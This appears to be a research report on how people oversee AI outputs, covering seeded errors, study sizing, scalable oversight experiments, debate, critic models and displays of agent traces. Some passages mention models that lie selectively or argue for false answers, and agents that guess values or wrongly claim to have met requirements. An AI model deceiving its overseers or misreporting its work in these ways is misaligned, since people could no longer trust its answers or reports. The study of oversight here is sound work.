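The last arm matters because a summary takes time to read. If two engineers without summaries catch more errors in the same total hours, the company should probably pay for the second engineer.

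The company also needs to know what would happen if nobody reviewed the code. The researchers can work this out without participants. When the AI is better than the person, adding the person tends to make the results worse, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. One reason, according to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, is that people responsible for a decision want to contribute something.

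Even a low rate of unnecessary rejections adds up. Suppose 5% of an agent's repairs are faulty, and an engineer catches 40% of those but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 repairs, she stops 20 faulty ones and sends back about 48 good ones. That may be worth it if a faulty repair can take the shop offline.

The error rate and, where possible, the errors themselves should come from the company's own records. Researchers can collect the agent's real failures, confirm them, and mix them with its successful work at the usual rate. If there are too few real failures, researchers can write errors and plant them, a method called seeding. Researchers know the correct answers for seeded errors, but these errors have several drawbacks.

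- They may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another, so the choice of errors can matter more than the explanation does.
- The explanation may give them away. If a researcher breaks the code but leaves the agent's summary unchanged, the two no longer match, and engineers with the summary get a clue they wouldn't have at work.
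- Extra failures can make people distrust the system. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate for this reason, and cited a study in which operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their workload.
- If researchers plant errors in live work, somebody has to remove the ones that engineers miss.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in everyday work to check whether reviewers are still alert, and giving those who miss them a break or retraining. They acknowledge that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge performance. It's unclear whether planted errors keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes testing seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and this also raised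 false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concluded that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A more recent paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, calls the tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn.

Time limits should resemble those in the real job. A fixed limit for each output prevents engineers from deciding where to spend their effort, which is a large part of supervision, so a single limit for the whole batch seems better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code after finding the defect, but a strict six-minute limit would still have prevented many of the successes.

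Participants should have the skills that the role requires. In the same experiment, people who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a study that recruited beginners could easily reach the wrong conclusion about professionals. The law also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Researchers can easily overlook authority in a laboratory, where a participant who stops an agent doesn't have to justify the delay to a manager.

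Before testing explanations, researchers should run a pilot without them. If engineers already catch 95% of the errors, explanations can barely improve the catch rate. If they catch none, the errors may be impossible to find with the tools provided. A pilot also shows how long a review takes and how often engineers reject good work. With 20 engineers reviewing five errors each, and the correlation assumed below between results from the same engineer, a measured catch rate of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 51%. That is too imprecise to compare explanations, but precise enough to show whether the task is far too easy or too hard.

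### How many wrong outputs?

Suppose that engineers catch 40% of errors without summaries, close to the 39% in the Python experiment, and the company would adopt the summaries if they raised this to 55%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of wrong outputs needed in each arm is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

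Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.55, and p is their average, 0.475. 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The top line is (1.384 + 0.588)², or 3.89, and dividing it by 0.15² gives about 173 wrong outputs per arm. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the engineers in each arm have to review 173 / 0.05, or about 3,460 outputs.

This assumes that all 173 results are independent. In practice, some engineers are more careful than others, so five results from one engineer provide less information than single results from five engineers. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the sample by:

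1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of errors each engineer sees, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same engineer. With five errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4. Each arm then needs about 242 wrong outputs and 4,840 reviews, which means 49 engineers who check about 100 outputs each. With two arms, the study needs 98 engineers, and every additional arm needs another 49.

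Smaller effects require far more data to detect. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 543 wrong outputs and nearly 11,000 reviews per arm under the same assumptions. If researchers split 71 hidden defects, the number in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, between two arms, they could reliably detect a rise from 40% only if it reached a little over 70%. A null result from a study of that size is weak evidence against modest benefits.

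If each engineer saw only one error, no correction would be needed, and 173 engineers could each review 20 outputs. This would require about 1,400 fewer reviews per arm, but each session would be too short to show how attention changes over a long day. The researchers should also use many different errors. If everyone sees the same five, the study has 242 wrong outputs but only five kinds of mistake, and the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the summary happened to suit those five.

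### More errors or normal behaviour

The easiest way to reduce the work is to raise the error rate. The table is based on five errors per engineer, as before, and five minutes per review.

| Error rate | Outputs per engineer | Reviews per arm | Hours per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 24,200 | 41.7 |
| 5% | 100 | 4,840 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 25 | 1,210 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 484 | 0.8 |

If 50% of the repairs are faulty, a study that would have taken each engineer more than a day takes no longer than a lunch break. But engineers who find faults that often will soon expect them. They will need less doubt to reject an output and will probably look harder, with or without a summary.

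Showing engineers many errors can distort the study's result in either direction. Suppose the summary's main benefit is to direct a bored engineer to the one file that matters. In a study with many errors, nobody is bored and everyone reads all the files, so the summary seems useless. Or suppose the summary reveals faults only to people who compare it carefully with the code. Engineers who expect faults will make that comparison, so the summary will look better than it would on a normal working day.

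Researchers could test whether the summary helps as much when errors are rare by randomising both the error rate and whether people see the summary. Detecting a 15-point difference between the summary's effects at two error rates takes about four times as many wrong outputs in total as detecting a single 15-point effect. A more practical plan is to use a high error rate to choose among several explanations, then test the best one against no explanation at the normal error rate, in sessions as long as a normal shift. The first stage could still discard an explanation that helps only inattentive people, so it makes sense to carry forward any explanation designed mainly to direct attention, even if it did poorly in that stage.

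## Can people judge answers beyond their expertise with help from the model?

People who ask a chatbot about surgery or contract law usually couldn't have produced the answer themselves, whereas an engineer reviewing an agent's repair often could have written it. As models improve, experts too will more often have to judge answers they couldn't have produced. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In many of these methods, the model helps people check its work, for example by answering their questions, listing possible flaws or arguing both sides.

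To test such help, researchers need participants who can't answer the questions and someone who can mark the results. They usually proceed as follows:

1. Experts write or check a set of questions and answers.
2. The researchers choose a model that does better on these questions than the participants would, but still makes mistakes.
3. Participants judge the model's answers with its help, and without talking to the experts.
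4. The researchers score the participants' judgments against the experts' answers.

This design is commonly called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The experts' answers are treated as the correct ones, which nobody will have once models outperform all experts. The design assumes that whatever helps a layperson judge today's model will also help an expert judge a better one. That may not hold, because experts, unlike laypeople, know how to check claims in their field.

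### The score to beat

If the model is right on 75% of the questions, a participant in such an experiment can score 75% by copying its answers without judging them. To show that they can judge the answers, people with the model's help therefore have to score higher than the model alone, as well as higher than they would without help.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. Let a be the model's accuracy and, as before, H and F the shares of its wrong and right answers that a person overturns. She beats copying if:

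a × (1 − F) + (1 − a) × H > a

which is the same as:

H / F > a / (1 − a)

A person checking a model that is right 75% of the time improves its answers only if she overturns wrong ones at more than three times the rate at which she overturns right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be above 19. So as a model gets better, a person whose judgment stays the same can go from improving its answers to making them worse.

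If missing an error is k times as bad as overturning a right answer, the ratio the supervisor needs is divided by k, so she can score below the model and still be worth having.

Some researchers remove the reward for copying by assigning the model a side, so that it argues for the wrong answer half the time and copying scores only 50%. This setup, called consultancy, gives them plenty of errors to study. But participants then have no good reason to trust the model, unlike people who use a model because it is usually right. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it chooses. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in their conference paper *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test in which a scalable oversight method gave human judges an advantage over open consultancy with a frontier model.

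### Answering what you know and copying the rest

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an influential early experiment in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. They did better than either the model alone or people without it. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on factual knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories too long to read in the five minutes participants had per question. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that these tactics helped.

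Recchia and colleagues later went through the transcripts and found that on MMLU, people sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5, p = 0.013). They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. One might expect the opposite if cross-examining the model had produced the gains. Recchia and colleagues think that some participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

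Suppose, for example, that a woman knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 65% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model's answers to the rest, she scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65, or 75.5%. She beats the model by 10.5 points without assessing any of its arguments. Her whole advantage comes from questions that she knows and the model gets wrong, so she would have no advantage over a later model that knows everything she knows.

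The transcripts are only indirect evidence for this, because people probably send more messages when a question is hard. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain on MMLU. It can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where participants hadn't read the stories and had little knowledge of their own to use. In the QuALITY conversations, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy.

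*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, describes the same team's experiment on what people can do when they have little knowledge to fall back on. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They told participants that the model was usually right and taught them the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had described.

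After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%), significantly less than the model's 75%. They did 16 points better than with their own guesses, but would have done 20 points better by copying the model's answers.

Their judgment still had some value, though. They ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 37.5%. Given their overall accuracy, they must have ended up with a wrong answer on about 103 of the 576 that it had got right, or 18%. The first rate is about 2.1 times the second, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6, but it had to be 3 times the second for them to match the model's accuracy. On these figures, an employer who thought a missed error at least one and a half times as bad as a lost right answer would do better with the participants than with the model alone.

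In 20 of the 72 cases where participants caught an error, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its responses, or did both. The remaining 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses. Looking for contradictions is a reasonable tactic with GPT-3.5, which dates from 2023, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it will fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

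### Twenty minutes of research

Those participants couldn't look anything up. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the UK to research 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability for each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and gave their probabilities again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave their probabilities a last time. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

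Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. For example, if the answer depended on a Lojban word for crying, GPT-4 suggested looking up that word. Another ten people, recruited separately, did the research without seeing any AI answer.

| Help | Accuracy | Accuracy from copying the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-3.5 | 69% | 75% |
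| Conversation with GPT-3.5, after its arguments for both answers | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, its suggested questions and web research | 73% | 75% |
| Web research only (ten people) | 73% | – |

The suggested questions made no significant difference (p = 0.19). Experts who looked at the suggestions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% would lead a layperson towards the truth, so the experiment tested mediocre guidance. Among the first 67 participants, those with the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. That gap disappeared among the other 39 participants, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer.

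People who saw GPT-4's answer seem to have mostly followed it. Among those who weren't shown the suggested questions, scores were typically within about two questions of GPT-4's. The ten people who worked without AI varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to say that research alone is as good as research with an AI answer, since the true average for research alone could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. But the highest scores suggest that someone who knew how to search could find the evidence.

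More troublingly, participants were surer of GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat in telling them apart. Still, people who weighed evidence correctly would on average become less sure of wrong answers as they read more. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One who couldn't follow a legal question reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

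Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes, which fits the participants' comments. Searches on these questions may also tend to turn up material that supports GPT-4's mistake, in which case people who hadn't seen its answer would have become more confident in it too. Comparing how confidence changes in people who research the same questions with and without first seeing the answer would help separate the two explanations. In either case, when a supervisor says she has looked into an answer and is now surer of it, that is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it sounds.

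### Lists of flaws

Unlike web research, a critique points people to possible flaws. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recount in *FindTheFlaws*.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reported a similar success with computer code at OpenAI. Critic models caught more bugs than hired human reviewers did. Reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones. They seem to have contributed mainly by rejecting the critic's false reports.

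That contribution is easy to overlook if a study counts only the flaws people find. A critic that complains about everything would help people find more flaws and also make them reject good work. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 40 | 60 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 900) | 90 | 225 |
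| Sensitivity d' | 1.03 | 0.93 |

With critiques, these invented reviewers catch 50% more errors but are slightly worse at telling good outputs from flawed ones. They have become more willing to reject outputs, and they send back almost seven more good ones for every extra error they catch. Real critiques may do much better, but counting only the flaws reviewers catch can't show whether they do.

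Counting flaws also differs from judging whether an output is good enough to use. A summary with five small flaws can still be usable, while a reviewer who finds four out of five flaws in another summary may have missed the only serious one. *FindTheFlaws* also points out that most experiments on scalable oversight record only whether judges reached the right verdict, not whether they found the real error. A judge who rejects a faulty proof because of a harmless step has reached the right verdict without finding the error, and may misjudge the next proof.

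To make better tests possible, *FindTheFlaws* collects long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. An experiment using these solutions could credit people for rejecting a flawed solution only if they name the marked error, and could measure how often they reject correct ones.

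It is less clear whether critiques help people judge answers beyond their expertise. Someone checking a summary can compare it with the text, and a professional programmer can run the code. A layperson who reads in a critique that a legal argument overlooks an exception to the hearsay rule still has to find out whether the exception exists and applies, much as the freelancers did when they looked into GPT-4's suggestions.

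### The model's two best answers

When a model has low confidence, it could show the person its two most likely answers instead of one, so that she at least knows the main alternative. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), as part of a larger study of when people can add anything to a model's answers.

The researchers started with 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long texts, difficult science and deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them without help, and so did GPT-5-mini. After setting aside one set of questions that the model almost always got right, the researchers used 952 questions for their main comparison. The model was right on 68.9% of these, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, so even a perfect rule for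 choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. A rule based on how confident each was reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain over the model alone was real.

The researchers offered help only on questions where the model was least confident. On 122 such questions, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. With this help, they were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model. The lead over the model is less than one question in 122, too small to show that people did better than they would have by copying the model's answers.

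Most of the improvement came from questions where the model's first answer was right. On those, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points (p = 0.006). When the first answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Sometimes the answers saved work, for instance by giving people a specific idea to check in a long text. On tedious questions, people used the answers as a shortcut and didn't check them.

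The two answers may still have helped people guard against the model's mistakes. The gain of 5.3 points could be real. The study also scored only final answers, and many questions had more than two possible answers, so people who correctly rejected the model's answer got no credit if they then chose another wrong one. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the effect of the explanations remains unknown.

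Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered those where its confidence was high, people could answer the rest, and the model combined the results. This helped on several kinds of question, raising accuracy by 25 points on those about long stories, but it brought no gain on any of the three sets about deception. When the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced a list of questions about gardening. None of them asked about the AI's behaviour, so a person who answered them all correctly would still have missed the deception.

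Deception was also where people came closest to the model without help. On one set of 60 questions, people were right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%, a difference of one question. People were better at noticing attempts at social manipulation, and the model was better at noticing technical threats. The model's confidence on the deception questions did not indicate whether it was right, so nobody could have used it to decide which cases to send to people.

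### Both sides of the argument

If people settle on the first answer they see, it may help to give them a proper argument against it. Recchia and colleagues tried this by having half of the 192 people who questioned GPT-3.5 read the model's argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. These participants moved less towards the model's own answer than the others did, and were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001).

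Overall, people who read the arguments scored 73% (95% confidence interval 69% to 77%), and people who hadn't scored 69% (65% to 73%). The arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved, but the model was wrong on only one question per participant, so even a large benefit on those questions would have raised the overall score only a little. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison on wrong answers. The result is promising, and somebody should repeat the study with more questions that the model gets wrong.

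In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds and can reply to each other. Researchers have mostly studied debate as a way of training models, but for the person judging, a debate is an explanation with two sides. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments with human judges, which had mixed results. Debates of one or two turns did not help people with hard questions about stories. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but this may be because they told the judge something new, which would help even an ideal decision-maker. But a layperson judging a debate about contract law may have every relevant fact and still be unable to weigh them.

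Carro and colleagues' study, from October 2026, included 507 people in five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects, and each offered a choice between a true and a false statement. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely ended exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false belief about the subject as a whole, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Participants chose a statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

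Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. From these counts, the rough 95% confidence interval for the gain is 7 to 26 points. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group improved by about 19 points more than the adviser group, with a wide interval of about 2 to 36 points.

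So debate probably helped people correct false beliefs, but it didn't make them good judges. Their accuracy after reading the debate was 57.6%, with an interval of about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% they would get by guessing between the two statements. They had started below 50% because so many of them held a false belief about the subject. Most of the gain came from those people, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below chance.

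Carro and colleagues don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen the true statement, so readers can't compare the judges' accuracy with the accuracy of copying its answers. But five other models, selected by the researchers as less capable than the debaters, chose the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time without any debate. On these questions, a person would have done far better by accepting one of those models' answers. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have subject experts check them.

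A defender of debate can reply that copying the model's answers is a good strategy only if the model is trying to be right. If a model answered ordinary questions honestly but lied on a few important ones, people who copied it would have high average accuracy and still be deceived on the important questions. This is a fair objection to using average accuracy as the only baseline. To answer it, researchers would have to include such lies and compare how many of them people catch with and without a debate. Assigning one debater to defend the false statement is a start, but the judges then know that one side must be wrong, and people reading an ordinary answer don't have that warning.

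Combining the votes of several judges was more accurate than relying on one. After the fact, the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and gave more weight to the more confident votes. The accuracy of the 72 groups rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). Letting people discuss the debate did not make them more accurate, but it did make them more confident, as the single adviser had.

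After reading a debate on a question, people were still more likely to judge it correctly when they were confident. Overall, 61.3% of their judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those they made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. A company could accept the confident judgments and send the rest to an expert. On these figures, the expert would review 72% of the cases, and a quarter of the accepted judgments would be wrong.

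## Do reasoning and action traces help people find mistakes?

Someone who checks an agent's work has to find the step that matters in a trace of what it did, often dozens of steps long, whereas the judge of a debate has only a few short arguments to weigh.

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, shows what such a trace usually contains. It runs a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser and other software on the user's behalf. The user first sees the agent's plan and can edit it. While the agent works, the interface describes each action in a line of text next to a live view of the browser. It also saves screenshots at regular intervals, links actions to the matching screenshots, and condenses groups of actions into short summaries. The trace ends with a final answer. A user who has been away can read all of this or only the last few lines.

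### What the agent took for granted

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies using this agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and tried to get correct results. One task was to work out how much a family with children aged two and five would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

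The most common mistake, made in six attempts, was to estimate the youth price when the agent couldn't find it. Only three of the six participants affected noticed, and none of the three arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have their own prices. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

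A guessed price is hard to spot because the multiplication and subtraction that follow can still be correct. The right assumption can also be unclear. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and of the three participants who saw this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

Some mistakes don't appear as a step that a reader can check. In another task, the agent had to find all the appetisers with tuna on a recipe site, and half of its ten attempts gave an incorrect list. In most of these, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. Even an accurate record of the agent's actions won't show a place it didn't look, so the reader has to think of that place herself.

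Many participants focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants had found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays and tested them on 12 people, eight of whom had been in the first study. The agent had already finished, and participants had to decide whether its answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

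- The flowchart showed the main actions in order, as connected boxes.
- The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked off if the agent had met them, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
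|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. Participants could answer that they didn't have enough information, and one of the researchers decided before the analysis when that answer was correct.

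People's reasons for their judgments are more informative than the ranking. When people accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible route without showing how well the agent carried out each step. With the specification, by contrast, some participants couldn't fit the separate items into a picture of what the agent had done. People went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. But one participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find.

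### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full trace with a specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked those that remained unknown, and a red cross marked those the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

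The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. When the judgments are treated as two separate groups, the formula is approximately:

g = (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) / pooled standard deviation × [1 − 3 / (4(n − 2) − 1)]

Here n is the total number of judgments. When people correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The difference of −41 seconds and the pooled standard deviation of 62 give an effect size of −0.67 before the correction and −0.65 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For results across all judgments, the researchers used a version that accounts for each person having used both interfaces.

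| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Twelve people are too few to settle much. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate harm to a large benefit. Only the last interval excludes zero, and only barely. It is also probably too narrow, because it treats every judgment as independent although some came from the same person. For a study in which 12 people use both interfaces to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the average change must be about 0.9 times the standard deviation of people's individual changes.

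The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. So in this sample the new interface helped people find errors sooner but didn't help them find more.

The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use.

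Changing when people get involved may not solve the problem either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) mentions a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, in which the strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Where checking goes wrong

In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people left the hidden defects in the agent's code more than half the time. But in 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required automatic checks by running examples, rereading the request or questioning the agent. The researchers worked out how far each attempt got.

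| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.

People most often failed by checking the code without checking anything relevant to the defect. In one task, code meant to add up a gym member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 cases, people did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

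Participants readily identified the visible failures, but a comment had already pointed out each fault, and nobody could move on until the checks passed. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that people can find an error themselves.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second half of the experiment, compared with 28% in the first. They did extra checks just as often as before (in about 91% of cases), but more of the checks were relevant, and they were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it. They may have learned from the feedback what to look for, although practice could also explain the gain. Their confidence still didn't indicate whether they had fixed a defect or missed it.

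The experiment shows how people oversee an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent's explanations help, because everyone had the same agent and could read its replies. It does suggest that a useful explanation might list the requirements that no test has covered, which would give an engineer more to work with than a message that the checks passed.

### Errors planted in written reasoning

Reasoning chains are simpler to study than agents, because researchers can plant one error in a short text and ask whether people see it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did this with 800 online workers. Each worker saw a picture and a short text describing one everyday moral situation, along with a model's verdict on whether it was acceptable and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some chains were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added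 a contradiction, or added a detail that wasn't in the picture or text. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Sensitivity d' |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The d' values are rough estimates that use the 15.5% as the false-alarm rate. People were about half as sensitive to missing steps as to the other errors, probably because a contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text. Some participants may also have noticed that a step was missing but considered it too obvious to need stating.

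Six AI models given the same task also had trouble with missing steps, flagging 30% to 68% of the chains that had them, compared with 70% to 94% of those with contradictions. Park and colleagues also had a model classify the errors in reasoning that the six models had written themselves, and missing steps were the most common kind. An automatic checker may therefore leave people with the errors they are worst at finding. Asking specifically about missing steps helps, but one such prompt, which caught 90% of them, also flagged half of the sound chains.

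People also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. They reported errors in 50.4% of chains with cautious words such as "might", 47.0% of those with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with confident words such as "definitely". The researchers conclude that confidence suppresses error detection. But these rates average about 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning, so they seem to include sound chains too. A confident tone may have made people less likely to report errors in any chain, sound or flawed, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

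People who missed an error rated their trust in the model at 3.12 out of 7, about the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23), while those who reported an error rated it at 1.99. This is consistent with people relying on reasoning unless they notice something wrong with it. The study can't show whether reading the reasoning helped anyone recognise a wrong verdict, because no group judged the verdict without it. Participants were also asked directly about errors, which most readers of a chatbot's reasoning are not.

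In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users said they lost track of long chains when a model revised earlier steps or jumped between ideas, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions. The researchers built ReasonDiag, a tool that draws these connections and marks suspicious sentences in red. In one chain about a baseball player's statistics, a model introduced a figure with "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established. A user could follow the red lines from the answer back to that figure.

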